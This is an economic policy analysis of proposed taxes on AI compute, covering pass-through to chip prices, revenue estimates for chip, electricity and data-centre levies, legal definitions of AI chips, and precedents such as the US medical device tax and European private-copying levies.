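The Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* accepts that a large fall in the demand for labour would cause fiscal trouble, but argues that it is far too early to rewrite the tax code in anticipation. In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell (2026) argue that uncertainty about AI's effect on workers is a reason to legislate now. In their model, any fixed tax or subsidy does serious damage if it rests on the wrong assumption about whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive.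 They propose a national sales tax on AI use, with a rate that rises when real wages fall and becomes a subsidy when they rise. It was the only policy they compared that improved welfare in both cases. An independent body would set the rate and would have to work out how much of a fall in wages came from AI rather than from other causes, such as a recession.

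## Prices, burdens and revenue at each point: a worked comparison

A compute tax can slow automation only if it raises what data centres pay for compute, so its effect on automation depends on how much of the tax ends up in the price. The comparison below uses a hypothetical chip that costs $10,000 to make, sells for $40,000 and runs for five years.

The numbers are invented but realistic. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's B200 chip at $30,000 to $40,000 and that of the newer GB300 at roughly $38,000 to $49,000, and thinks AI chips typically last three to six years. It estimates that the B200 costs around $6,400 to manufacture, excluding research, software and networking (*NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*). The imaginary chip's gross margin is 75%, close to the 74.8% Nvidia reported for the whole company in the quarter that ended in October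 2026.

### Why the point of levy need not change the price

Suppose every government agrees to a $4,000 tax on each of these chips. Nvidia could pay it when it sells the chip, or the data centre could pay it when it installs the chip. The data centre's total cost would be the same either way, although it might expect to do better if Nvidia pays.

Call that total cost $p$, including any tax the data centre pays itself. If Nvidia pays the tax, it receives $p$ and gives $4,000 to the government. If the data centre pays, it gives $4,000 to the government and the rest to Nvidia. Nvidia keeps $p - 4{,}000$ either way, and spends $10,000 of it on production. The number of chips that data centres buy, $D(p)$, depends only on their total cost. So in both cases Nvidia looks for the $p$ that gives it the most profit:

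$$\max_p\,(p - 4{,}000 - 10{,}000)\,D(p).$$

Little changes if TSMC pays the tax at the factory and adds it to Nvidia's bill. Nvidia's cost per chip is then $14,000, so its profit at any given price is the same as in the previous case, and it charges the same price.

This works only if the tax reaches every chip once and takes the same amount from each. A percentage tax therefore needs a different rate at each stage. To collect $4,000 per chip, a government would have to charge 40% of the production cost or 10% of Nvidia's price. If a complete server costs 40% more than the chips inside it, the rate on servers would be about 7%.

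An annual charge on working chips also has to allow for interest. For an investor who needs an 8% return, paying $4,000 today costs as much as paying about $1,000 at the end of each of the next five years. The government would collect about $5,000 in total, but over five years instead of immediately.

### Coverage and the treasury that collects

No real tax would cover every chip. Say TSMC makes 100 of these chips in Taiwan for Nvidia, which sells 70 to data centres in the United States and 30 to data centres in other countries. If sales stay the same, a tax of $4,000 per chip would raise the following amounts.

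| Levy | Chips taxed | Revenue | Collected by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production tax on TSMC | 100 | $400,000 | Taiwan |
| Production tax on Nvidia | 100 | $400,000 | United States |
| Taiwanese export tax | 100 | $400,000 | Taiwan |
| US import tariff | 70 | $280,000 | United States |
| US tax on chips in data centres | 70 | $280,000 | United States |
| US charge on sales abroad | 30 | $120,000 | United States |

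One government's tax can also reduce another's revenue. Each $1,000 of a Taiwanese tax that Nvidia absorbs reduces its profit by $1,000, so the US Treasury loses $210 at the ordinary 21% corporate rate. A US tax also reduces corporate tax receipts this way, so its net revenue is always somewhat less than the amount it collects.

Partial coverage can change the price as well. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell to a data centre in Ireland if an American one won't pay enough, so it has no reason to accept less from the American buyer, after tax, than the Irish buyer would pay. A tax that applies only in the United States would then fall mostly on American buyers. If every country charged the same tax, Nvidia would have no untaxed buyers and would probably have to absorb more of it.

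### Timing and the chips already installed

A one-off tax brings in money sooner than an annual charge on new chips. Suppose data centres buy a million of the imaginary chips every year. The one-off tax raises $4 billion in its first year. The annual charge raises about $1 billion in the first year and reaches its full $5 billion in the fifth. If it also applies to the four million chips already running, it raises $5 billion from the start.

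An annual charge also gives data centres a reason to replace old chips sooner, because the charge ends when they retire a chip. A data centre that has already paid $4,000, by contrast, gets nothing back for retiring a chip after three years.

Buyers can avoid a one-off tax by ordering before it starts, but they probably won't order long before. Buying a $40,000 chip a year early costs $3,200 in interest at 8%, which is most of the $4,000 saved in tax, and by the end of the year the same money would buy a much better chip.

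A one-off tax on new chips gives an advantage to companies that already own many chips. If the tax adds $4,000 to the price of a new chip, a data centre that buys one has to earn about $1,000 more a year from it. Rents for computing should rise until it can. A company with an untaxed chip can charge the higher rent too. If that chip has three years of use left, its value rises by about $2,600, or by about half that if it does half as much work as a new one.

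Most of this gain would go to the hyperscalers, since they own most of the world's AI compute. A new cloud company would have to buy all its chips at the higher price and compete with companies that bought theirs tax-free. But the advantage might not last long. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, today's chips would make up a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. A tax heavy enough to slow new purchases would make the advantage last longer.

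Taxing every working chip removes the advantage of already owning chips. In effect, it adds a one-off tax on existing chips to the tax on new ones, much as a consumption tax in Korinek and Lockwood's model includes a one-off tax on existing wealth. Companies have already bought the existing chips, so the one-off tax raises money without deterring those purchases. But companies may hesitate to buy more if they expect another surprise tax.

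Lawmakers may prefer to protect owners anyway. Ron Wyden's plan for a tax on data-centre receipts, set out in the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, would give relief for equipment in service before 2024. If a data centre had $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, its tax would fall by 20%. The largest operators, which include many of the companies that a one-off tax on new chips would favour, would not get this relief.

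### How much of the tax Nvidia would pass on

Nvidia has so much power over its prices that treating it as a monopoly is a reasonable first approximation. A monopolist charges the most profitable price, and how a tax changes that price depends on how buyers respond.

Under a 10% ad valorem tax on the price the buyer pays, Nvidia keeps 90 cents of each dollar and chooses its price to solve

$$\max_p\,(0.9p - 10{,}000)\,D(p) \;=\; \max_p\,0.9\left(p - \frac{10{,}000}{0.9}\right)D(p).$$

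The 0.9 in front reduces Nvidia's profit but does not change which price is most profitable. That price depends on the term in brackets, where the production cost has risen from $10,000 to $11,111. A 10% tax therefore changes the price by as much as an extra $1,111 of production cost would.

Suppose first that demand is linear, so that each $1,000 on the price puts off the same number of buyers. For $40,000 to be the most profitable price before the tax, sales would have to reach zero at $70,000. The best price is then halfway between $70,000 and the production cost:

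$$p = \frac{70{,}000 + 11{,}111}{2} \approx 40{,}556.$$

The price rises by only $556, to $40,556. The government collects 10% of that, or about $4,056. Nvidia absorbs $3,500 of the tax and passes the rest, about 14%, on to buyers.

A per-unit tax of $4,056 would raise the same sum from each chip as the ad valorem tax but would increase the price by half the tax, or $2,028. The price effects differ because Nvidia would owe $4,056 per chip whatever it charged, whereas its bill under the ad valorem tax grows with its price, which makes price rises less attractive.

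Now suppose that demand has constant elasticity, meaning that each 1% increase in price reduces sales by the same percentage. For the imaginary chip, that percentage has to be about 1.33%, and the most profitable price is always four times the cost. The 10% tax raises the price to $44,444. The $4,444 increase equals the whole tax, so buyers bear all of it.

| Demand | Tax on each chip | New price | Price rise | Fall in sales |
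|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10% of price ($4,056) | $40,556 | $556 | 2% |
| Linear | Fixed $4,056 | $42,028 | $2,028 | 7% |
| Constant elasticity | 10% of price ($4,444) | $44,444 | $4,444 | 13% |
| Constant elasticity | Fixed $4,444 | $57,778 | $17,778 | 39% |

The surprising result in the last row follows from assuming that the company always charges four times its cost, so every $1 of per-unit tax adds $4 to the price. Real buyers would probably switch to other chips long before the price reached $57,778.

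By the same arithmetic, taxing the foundry would raise less revenue. A tax of $1,111 per chip on TSMC would also raise Nvidia's cost to $11,111, so prices would rise and Nvidia's sales would fall by as much as under the 10% tax. But the government would collect $1,111 per chip instead of more than $4,000. The lower revenue might not matter to someone whose aim is to slow AI down.

Nobody has measured which kind of demand Nvidia faces, but two weak clues suggest that it would absorb part of a tax. One is the price of the H200, an improved H100 with about $1,000 of extra memory. Even ignoring its better performance, the H200 should have sold for about $4,000 more than the H100 if demand had constant elasticity, or about $500 more if demand was linear. Epoch AI reports that SemiAnalysis listed both chips at $24,000 in 2024, though it suspects some rounding.

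The other clue is Nvidia's profit margin. A company that always charges four times its cost keeps a 75% margin as its cost rises, but with linear demand the margin shrinks. Memory for Nvidia's latest rack of chips costs over $2 million, more than five times as much as for the previous rack, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The expected fall fits linear demand better, but margins can also dip for other reasons when a company starts shipping a new product.

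### A one-cent tax on electricity

A tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data-centre electricity would be much lighter than a 10% tax on chips. Suppose the imaginary chip draws 1.4 kilowatts and never stops. Over five years it uses

$$1.4 \times 8{,}760 \times 5 = 61{,}320 \text{ kilowatt-hours},$$

on which the tax is about $613, or 1.5% of the chip's price.

The actual tax would be higher because it also applies to the electricity that runs the cooling and the rest of the server. Epoch AI says a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips, so the tax doubles to about $1,230, or 3% of the chip's price. To collect $4,000 over five years, the rate would need to be about 3.3 cents per kilowatt-hour.

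An electricity tax applies to chips that are already installed, and it charges less for idle chips. But the tax on the $40,000 chip would be no higher than on a $20,000 chip that used the same power, so it would be a larger share of the price of cheap, inefficient hardware.

### How the rates drift apart

A government could set three taxes that would each collect $4,000 on the imaginary chip today: 10% of its price, a fixed sum per chip, or a fixed sum per unit of computing power. Within a few years, the three taxes would collect very different amounts per chip.

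The past decade gives an idea of how much the three taxes can diverge. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and performs about 200 times as well. Suppose a government had introduced an ad valorem tax, a tax per chip and a tax on computing power in 2016, each set at 10% of the P100's price, and had raised the fixed sums only with inflation. On a GB300, the ad valorem tax would still be 10% of the price, while the tax per chip would have shrunk to about 1.8%. The tax on computing power would have grown to more than three and a half times the chip's price, which would have stopped anyone from buying it.

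Recent progress has been at least as fast. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. At that pace, if the price of a chip stayed at $40,000, a tax on computing power that starts at $4,000 per chip would reach about $29,000 in five years, or 73% of the price. Epoch AI's range of 36% to 66% for annual growth would put the tax between 47% and 126% of the price. To keep the tax at 10% of the price under 49% growth, the government would have to cut the rate by about a third every year.

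The tax per chip has the opposite problem. Wccftech puts the price of Nvidia's newest chip at about $55,000, so a fixed $4,000 tax would be only 7% of it. Nvidia could also reduce its tax bill by putting more computing power into fewer chips, and the law would have to define what counts as one chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Epoch AI counts each package once, which gives 3 million.

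An ad valorem tax avoids all this and is probably the safest choice for a finance ministry. A tax on computing power becomes heavier as chips become more capable, which would suit someone who wants to slow AI, at least up to a point.

### What each levy could raise

Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, a rate of about $430 billion a year. This includes cables and other networking equipment. Computing hardware has made up 80–85% of the total in recent years, according to Epoch AI, so sales of AI chips and servers are probably about $350 billion a year. A 10% tax on them would raise about $35 billion a year if sales stayed the same.

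The two demand curves reduce this surprisingly little. With linear demand, sales fall by 2% and revenue is about $34.8 billion. With constant elasticity, sales fall by 13%, but each remaining chip sells for more and is taxed more, so revenue is about $33.8 billion. These figures leave out smuggling, relocation and any switch to other companies' chips. They also leave out the corporate tax that the US Treasury would lose on Nvidia's reduced profit, which in the linear case would be about $7 billion a year at the full 21% rate.

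Taxing production costs would raise far less than taxing sales at the same rate. Epoch AI estimates that the components of the AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost $52 billion in 2025, so a 10% tax on them would have raised $5.2 billion that year. Nvidia alone sold $111 billion of computing products in nine months of 2025, and a 10% tax on those sales would have raised $11.1 billion.

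The most detailed published estimate for a border levy comes from CCIA, a trade association for technology companies that opposes the tariff in question. CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) considers what would happen if a 25% US tariff on chips, which currently exempts American data centres, covered their chips and servers. It assumes that 78% of data-centre spending goes on computing equipment, that the United States imports 80% of that equipment, and that buyers bear practically the whole tariff. Multiplying the three percentages gives

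$$0.78 \times 0.80 \times 0.25 = 15.6\%$$

of the cost of a data centre. On a forecast of $2.25 trillion in US data-centre spending over five years, this comes to about $70 billion a year before anyone cancels a project.

CCIA then assumes that a 25% tariff would lead companies to cancel, postpone or move abroad about a fifth of their planned building. The share is 10% for hyperscalers, which can pay out of their own cash, and 40% for developers that rely on debt. If the tariff applied to the remaining four-fifths, it would raise about $56 billion a year. CCIA expects a 10% tariff to affect only a tenth of the building, and a tariff on the rest would raise about $25 billion. Even on the figures of CCIA, which opposes the tariff, a 25% rate would raise more than twice as much as a 10% rate and would still be well below the point where a higher rate brings in less money.

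CCIA bases its estimate of lost construction on judgements about three groups of companies rather than measured responses to past taxes. It also assumes full pass-through because there are few suppliers, but a lack of competition doesn't guarantee full pass-through. The monopolist with linear demand has no competitors and passes on only a small part of an ad valorem tax. If Nvidia absorbed some of the tariff, fewer projects would be lost.

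The spending forecast, on the other hand, averages $450 billion a year, which may be too low. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion for 2026 alone. That total is worldwide and includes things other than data centres, such as Amazon's warehouses, but it is still hard to reconcile with $450 billion for the whole US industry.

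Charges on exports to a single country raise little by comparison. A Wall Street research firm estimated the revenue from the US charge on sales to China at about $2 billion, according to the Tax Policy Center. Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre chips there in its latest forecast.

Electricity taxes also raise modest sums. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, would charge data centres above one megawatt one cent per kilowatt-hour. Its sponsor, Andrea Salinas, expects it to raise about $1.76 billion a year from current electricity use (Capitol Releases). This implies that American data centres use 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year for everything from AI to email. Virginia already charges 1.1 cents and expects up to $600 million a year (CalMatters, 2026).

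There is no official revenue estimate for a tax on receipts, because Wyden's staff have proposed only a "low single-digit rate". *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* (Michel 2026) applies a 3% rate to a model data centre that costs $1 billion and has $220 million a year in revenue, which gives a tax of $6.6 million a year. Wyden's staff put hyperscalers' data-centre spending this year at about $700 billion. If all of that spending produced revenue at the same ratio, a 3% tax would raise roughly $4.6 billion a year from this year's data centres, and more as companies built others.

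That figure could be too high or too low. Some of the $700 billion will go to data centres abroad, which the tax might not reach. But AI data centres probably need more revenue than Michel's model includes. To earn 8% on a chip that lasts five years, a company has to take in about 25% of the chip's price every year, plus enough to cover electricity and staff.

A tax on AI services has a base that is harder to determine. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Greg Casar's bill would charge 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is higher, with rates that rise with unemployment. At the starting rate, each $100 billion of AI revenue would bring in at least $3 billion.

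The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes on investment, has estimated the revenue from a bill by Senator Mark Warner that would stop companies from immediately deducting the full cost of equipment for AI data centres. The bill is not a compute tax, but it would also make chips more expensive to own. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson) estimates that it would raise $29.9 billion over ten years if the size of the economy stayed the same, and $18.2 billion after allowing for lower income and payroll tax revenue in a slightly smaller economy.

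They assume that half of data centres would count as AI data centres and that a tenth would escape by meeting an environmental standard. Before the wider effects, less favourable assumptions give $17.5 billion and more favourable ones give $46.6 billion. Most of the money arrives in the first four years, and by 2034 the change loses money, because companies would then be taking deductions they would otherwise have taken earlier. Revenue from a permanent excise would not fade in this way, but the excise would reduce what other taxes bring in, and none of the simpler estimates above fully includes this loss.

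| Levy | What it applies to | Yearly revenue before firms respond | Yearly revenue after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on Nvidia's AI chips and servers | $350 billion of sales worldwide | $35 billion | $34–35 billion |
| 10% on AI chip components | $52 billion of costs in 2025 | $5.2 billion | $4.6–5.1 billion |
| 25% US tariff on chips and servers | CCIA's forecast of US data-centre spending | $70 billion | $56 billion |
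| 10% US tariff on chips and servers | The same forecast | $28 billion | $25 billion |
| One cent per kilowatt-hour | 176 billion kilowatt-hours in the US | $1.76 billion | No estimate |
| 3% on data-centre receipts | One year's new data centres | $4.6 billion | No estimate |
| No immediate deduction for AI data centres | Ten-year average, by Lautz and colleagues | $3.0 billion | $1.8 billion |

The figures in the last column are not strictly comparable. Those for chips and components use the two demand curves, those for the tariffs use CCIA's guesses about lost projects, and the last figure allows for a smaller economy.

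Even a 10% tax that raises $35 billion would bring in only about 0.1% of US GDP. Anton Korinek, quoted in Economic Forces, has said that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money", and he is right at today's prices and moderate rates. But the tax base is growing quickly. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose by 110% in a year, and if the base doubled twice more, the same tax would raise about $140 billion.

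## Taxing chips at production: supply-chain data and older manufacturing levies

No government appears to tax AI chips when they are made. The two chip taxes on Ramzanali's list of American options apply to computer equipment and to imports or exports, not to manufacture. The US manufacturers' excises listed in eCFR's *Manufacturers and Retailers Excise Taxes* cover goods such as tyres, coal, vaccines and fuel-inefficient cars, but not chips. Taiwan subsidises chip research and manufacturing, according to IEA's *Government support to the domestic semiconductor industry*.

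Fear of a new levy unsettled investors in South Korea in 2026, after Kim Yong-beom, the president's chief of staff for policy, proposed a "national dividend" from the AI chip boom. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean official proposes citizen dividend* reports that the main share index fell by as much as 5.1% before Kim explained that he meant existing tax revenue, not a new levy on profits. The government has since planned a fund to invest the extra revenue. The Next Web's *South Korea plans a 'future response fund'* (2026) reports a projection that Samsung's and SK Hynix's profits will rise from 90 trillion won to over 600 trillion won this year. At that level, the ordinary profit tax would bring in so much extra revenue that South Korea has little need for an excise on memory chips.

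The evidence on production taxes is indirect. Supply-chain data show how many companies would pay, export rules show how a law might define an AI chip, and levies on other goods suggest what problems might arise.

### Who would pay, and what would escape

A production tax could be an excise charged when chips leave the foundry, a royalty on the designer's sales, or an upstream charge on chipmaking tools or high-bandwidth memory.

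| Design | Who pays | Who could collect | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excise at the foundry | Mainly TSMC | Taiwan, or the United States for chips made there or imported | Chips from untaxed foundries, and the value the designer adds |
| Royalty on the designer's sales | Nvidia, AMD and other designers | Mainly the United States | Chinese designers, and chips for a company's own use unless the law values them |
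| Charge on chipmaking tools | ASML and other toolmakers | The Netherlands, Japan and the United States | Chips made with tools that foundries already own |
| Charge on high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and the United States | Chinese memory, and AI chips that use another kind |

Taiwan could collect a foundry excise most easily. The United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, according to President Trump's January 2026 proclamation on chip tariffs in the Federal Register, so a tax on American factories alone would miss most of the supply. But US excise law already treats an importer as a manufacturer, which would let the United States tax a chip from Taiwan in the same way as one from TSMC's plant in Arizona. The US tax would still not apply to a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to a data centre in Ireland.

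The main weakness of a foundry excise is its small base, which excludes Nvidia's margin and the chip's memory. TSMC doesn't make the memory, which accounts for about half of a B200's production cost. The excise would raise roughly a tenth as much as a tax at the same rate on Nvidia's price.

A royalty would apply to that higher price, and the United States could collect most of it from one company, Nvidia. But Nvidia could reduce what it owes by charging less for its chips and more for the networking equipment and software it also sells, so the law would need a rule for dividing the price of a bundle. The law would also have to cover sales by foreign subsidiaries, or Nvidia could avoid the royalty by booking sales in another country.

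An export tax appears to violate the US Constitution, according to the Tax Policy Center's analysis of the charge on sales to China, so an American production tax would probably have to exempt chips that leave the United States for a foreign buyer. The ban may not cover chips shipped directly from Taiwan to Ireland, because they never leave an American port. A royalty could then apply to those chips, but Nvidia would have a strong reason to challenge that in court.

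*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which compares ways of enforcing rules on AI through its hardware, lists chipmaking equipment, silicon wafers and the patterned masks used to print circuits on them as the furthest upstream point of enforcement. Equipment is probably too far upstream to tax. Foundries use the same machines for phone chips, and they would pay nothing on the machines they already have. The tax would mostly discourage new factories, at a time when AI companies can't get enough chips.

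High-bandwidth memory is a better target because AI chips use most of it. A tax could be a fixed sum per gigabyte, which would spare officials from deciding what counts as an AI chip. But the tax base is again small. Collecting $4,000 from the roughly $3,200 of memory in a B200 would require a 125% rate, which would give designers a strong reason to use less of this memory, or none. Groq, for example, built its AI chips around memory on the processor itself.

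### How a law could define an AI chip

A tax could use the definition of restricted chips in existing US export rules. The 2022 and 2023 rules restrict chips based on total performance, performance density and whether companies design or market them for data centres, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

Total processing performance is the maximum number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is

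$$1{,}979 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800.$$

Chips process longer numbers more slowly, so multiplying by the length prevents a designer from lowering the score just by quoting the speed for longer numbers. Performance density is this score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and is about 19 for the H100.

The 2023 rules require a full licence for a data-centre chip that has either a score of at least 4,800, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The density test stops designers from avoiding the requirement by splitting one large chip into smaller ones. A quarter of an H100 would score just under 4,000 but would be as dense as the whole chip, so it would still need a licence.

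Chip designers have adjusted their products to fall below these thresholds. CSET lists six products that Nvidia made by disabling parts of existing chips, including the A800, the H800 and the H20, and says Intel did the same with its Gaudi chips. The A800 was an A100 with slower links to other chips, because the first version of the rules had a threshold for those links. When the government dropped that threshold and tightened the others, Nvidia produced the H20. Its score of about 2,370 is just below 2,400, the score at which a chip of its density would have faced a lighter licensing requirement.

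A tax would probably cause much less of this. A chip that fails the export test may lose the whole Chinese market, whereas a chip that fails a tax test costs 10% more. If buyers pay in proportion to performance, a designer gains from weakening a chip only when the loss of performance is smaller than the tax. With a 10% tax that starts at a score of 4,800, this would be worthwhile for chips scoring up to

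$$4{,}800 \div 0.9 \approx 5{,}330.$$

Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, which scores about 5,285, is within that range. The H100 is far outside it, because Nvidia would have to give up 70% of the chip's performance to save a tenth of its price. The range widens as the tax rate rises, and a 50% tax would make it worthwhile to weaken chips scoring up to 9,600.

Lawmakers could soften the threshold by raising the tax in steps, as the US gas guzzler tax does for cars with poor fuel economy. Under this manufacturers' excise, cars that get at least 22.5 miles per gallon owe nothing, those just below owe $1,000, and those just below 21.5 owe $1,300, according to FedLexGraph's *Manufacturers Excise Taxes*. The first step is still large, since a carmaker saves $1,000 per car by going from 22.4 to 22.5 miles per gallon but only $300 by going from 21.4 to 21.5. A chip tax charged only on performance above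 the threshold would have no steps.

The bigger problem may be ordinary chips that become good at AI. CSET analysed over 900 chip products and found that three Tachyum processors and Tesla's D1 might need a full licence for export to China, and that 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre processors might need an expedited one. The government probably didn't mean to restrict general-purpose processors, but their designers have been adding circuits for the calculations AI uses, so more of them will exceed any fixed threshold. Their scores are also disputable, because a processor can run at more than one speed and its maker often doesn't publish the figure required under the rules. An exporter who is unsure of a chip's score can apply for a licence, but a company has to put an exact figure on its tax return.

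High-bandwidth memory and transistor counts could help a tax office identify AI chips. Under the export rules, foundries should check customers' design files for high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, and must investigate if they find both. General-purpose processors rarely use this memory, so a definition that requires it would exclude most of them, apart from a few Xeons. It would also exclude some AI chips, such as Groq's. TSMC can check both features before it makes any chips, so a tax collected at the foundry would not depend on anyone's account of how the chips will be used.

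The United States has already written one tax this way. Its 25% import tariff of January 2026 combines three customs codes with performance criteria, according to KPMG's *e-Tax Alert* (2026). The codes cover computing equipment and parts, and the criteria limit the tariff to particular advanced chips.

### Chips that are never sold

Google uses most of its TPUs itself, so a tax on sales would miss them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that Amazon (Trainium and Inferentia), Microsoft (Maia), Alibaba and Huawei also develop chips for their own services. If Congress taxed only sales, it would encourage the largest cloud companies to replace Nvidia's chips with their own, and smaller companies that can't afford to design a chip would pay the tax.

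American excise law has dealt with this problem for decades. Under Internal Revenue Service (2013) rules, a dairy that builds a truck body and uses it in its own business owes tax on it when the use begins. The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Use by manufacturer or importer considered sale*, bases the tax on the price of "such or similar articles" in ordinary trade. If the company regularly sells the same thing wholesale to unrelated buyers, the tax office uses the company's lowest established wholesale price. Otherwise, it constructs a price by looking at how makers of similar goods sell theirs.

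The tax on a TPU would depend heavily on the comparison used to value it. Epoch AI estimates that a v5p is worth about $6,000 based on what Google pays its suppliers and over $11,000 based on Nvidia's price for the same computing power. A 10% tax would therefore be about $600 or more than $1,100. Google could argue that a TPU is worth less than an Nvidia chip of equal computing power because it runs less software. Nvidia would complain if its competitor's chips were taxed at cost while its own were taxed at a price that includes a 75% margin. Once Google sells enough TPUs to unrelated companies, the tax office can use those sale prices, which will give Google a reason to keep the lowest of them low.

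Unlike an ad valorem tax, a fixed tax per unit of computing power can be calculated without knowing the chip's price. This is its main advantage, but the government would have to keep cutting the rate as chips improved.

The law would also have to define who counts as the chip's manufacturer. Under the same US regulations, a customer that supplies the materials and keeps ownership throughout can count as the manufacturer instead of the company that does the work. TSMC buys its own silicon, so it would probably be the manufacturer of the bare processor. But if Nvidia owned the processors and memory it sent for packaging, it could be the manufacturer of the finished chip. Faivre and Cen distinguish the taxpayer, who owes the tax, from the remitter, who sends it in. A chip tax could use that distinction to make the designer liable regardless of its contracts, while the foundry reports how many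 chips it delivered.

A chip tax needs a separate rule for servers. US excises often exempt goods sold for further manufacture, and an assembler such as Foxconn builds chips into servers. If the law exempted the sale of a chip to the assembler and did not tax the server, the chip would never be taxed.

### What older levies show

The 2.3% US tax on medical devices, which began in 2013, is a useful precedent because it is recent and Congress imposed it on technical products to raise money. Gravelle and Lowry (2015), in *The Medical Device Excise Tax*, cite a projection that it would raise about $38 billion over ten years. Lower receipts from other taxes would offset nearly a quarter of that, leaving $29 billion.

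The US medical device tax initially brought in less than expected. The tax office had forecast between 9,000 and 15,000 returns and $1.2 billion for the first half of 2013, but received 5,107 returns and $913 million, according to the Tax Foundation. An audit by TIGTA, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, found that officials could not work out which of the manufacturers registered with the Food and Drug Administration owed the tax. That problem is unlikely with AI chips because there are few main designers, and the harder questions concern prices and definitions.

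The medical device tax treated trade as an American chip tax probably would, exempting exports and applying equally to imports. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (CBPP) argues in *Keep the Medical Device Tax* that a manufacturer therefore could not avoid the tax by moving a factory abroad. CBPP supported the tax, but this argument is sound. Together with the exemptions for retail goods and further manufacture, the export exemption left only about half the industry's output subject to the tax, according to CBPP's *Excise Tax on Medical Devices Should Not Be Repealed*. The Congressional Research Service, where Gravelle and Lowry worked, also expected little damage, with output and jobs in the industry falling by no more than 0.2%.

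A chip tax with the same rules would lose less revenue to exports, because roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Exempting exports would protect chip factories, but it would also give companies a reason to build data centres abroad, since a chip installed in Ireland, for example, would be exempt.

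Congress suspended the device tax from 2016 and repealed it in 2019, after companies and members of both parties lobbied against it. A tax with few taxpayers is easy to collect, but those taxpayers also know how much they would gain from repeal.

European private-copying levies resemble a compute tax more closely, because they charge for hardware based on what people might do with it. EU law allows countries to let people copy music and films for private use, as long as rights holders get fair compensation. Most countries raise the money from manufacturers and importers of phones, memory cards and other storage. Rates vary widely. France has charged about €14 on a new phone with plenty of storage, while Germany has charged €6.25, and half that for a business phone. The French levy has generally raised between €200 million and €300 million a year.

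Businesses objected to paying levies for copies they never made. In the *Padawan* case of 2010, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Spain could not apply its levy indiscriminately to equipment clearly meant for uses other than private copying, so governments had to provide exemptions or refunds. The *Opus* case of 2011 involved a German company that had sold blank media online to Dutch customers without paying the Dutch levy. The court held that the Netherlands had to make sure the compensation for copyright holders was collected even though the seller was in another country.

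Then people began to keep copies in the cloud. The court decided in *Austro-Mechana v Strato* (2022) that these also count as private copies, but that a country need not charge the cloud company if rights holders receive fair compensation another way. A levy on storage no longer tracked copying well, though it still raised money.

If a chip tax were intended to pay for lost jobs, weather forecasters and drug researchers would soon ask for refunds, with some justification. The US chip tariff already exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups and some other uses, according to KPMG. Exemptions like these would require evidence from thousands of users for a tax that three or four companies could have paid at the factory.

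### Few taxpayers and untaxed foundries

The best argument for taxing production is that there would be few taxpayers, and the supply-chain data support it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, measures concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten companies of equal size score 1,000. Advanced packaging scores 8,100, because TSMC does about 90% of it. High-bandwidth memory scores 4,174 and chip-design software 2,030. Dividing 10,000 by each score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same concentration, which is about 1.2 for packaging, 2.4 for memory and 4.9 for design software.

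The study also finds that one company supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, while Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of AI compute at just over 60%. The figures measure different things, and part of the gap may be chips that companies make for their own use and never sell. If so, the gap roughly indicates how much a tax on sales would miss.

Production could move only slowly because the industry is so concentrated. IFP reports that demand for TSMC's most advanced production in late 2025 was three times what it could supply, and that some customers were offering double the normal price. These customers would not leave over a 10% excise, and they would struggle to find another foundry. AWS's and Google's chips, like Nvidia's, depend on TSMC's packaging. If only Taiwan charged the tax, the first production to leave would probably go to TSMC's own factories in Arizona or to Samsung. Little of it would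 go to China at first.

IFP's estimate of Chinese output helps to explain why. IFP calculates that the US rules of January 2026 could permit exports of up to a million H200s to China, with about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could produce in 2026. That puts Chinese production at the equivalent of around 250,000 H200s. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so China's output comes to roughly 2% of the almost 11 million H100-equivalents the world added in 2025. The estimate dates from March 2026 and depends on how many working chips Chinese foundries can make, which outsiders can't observe well.

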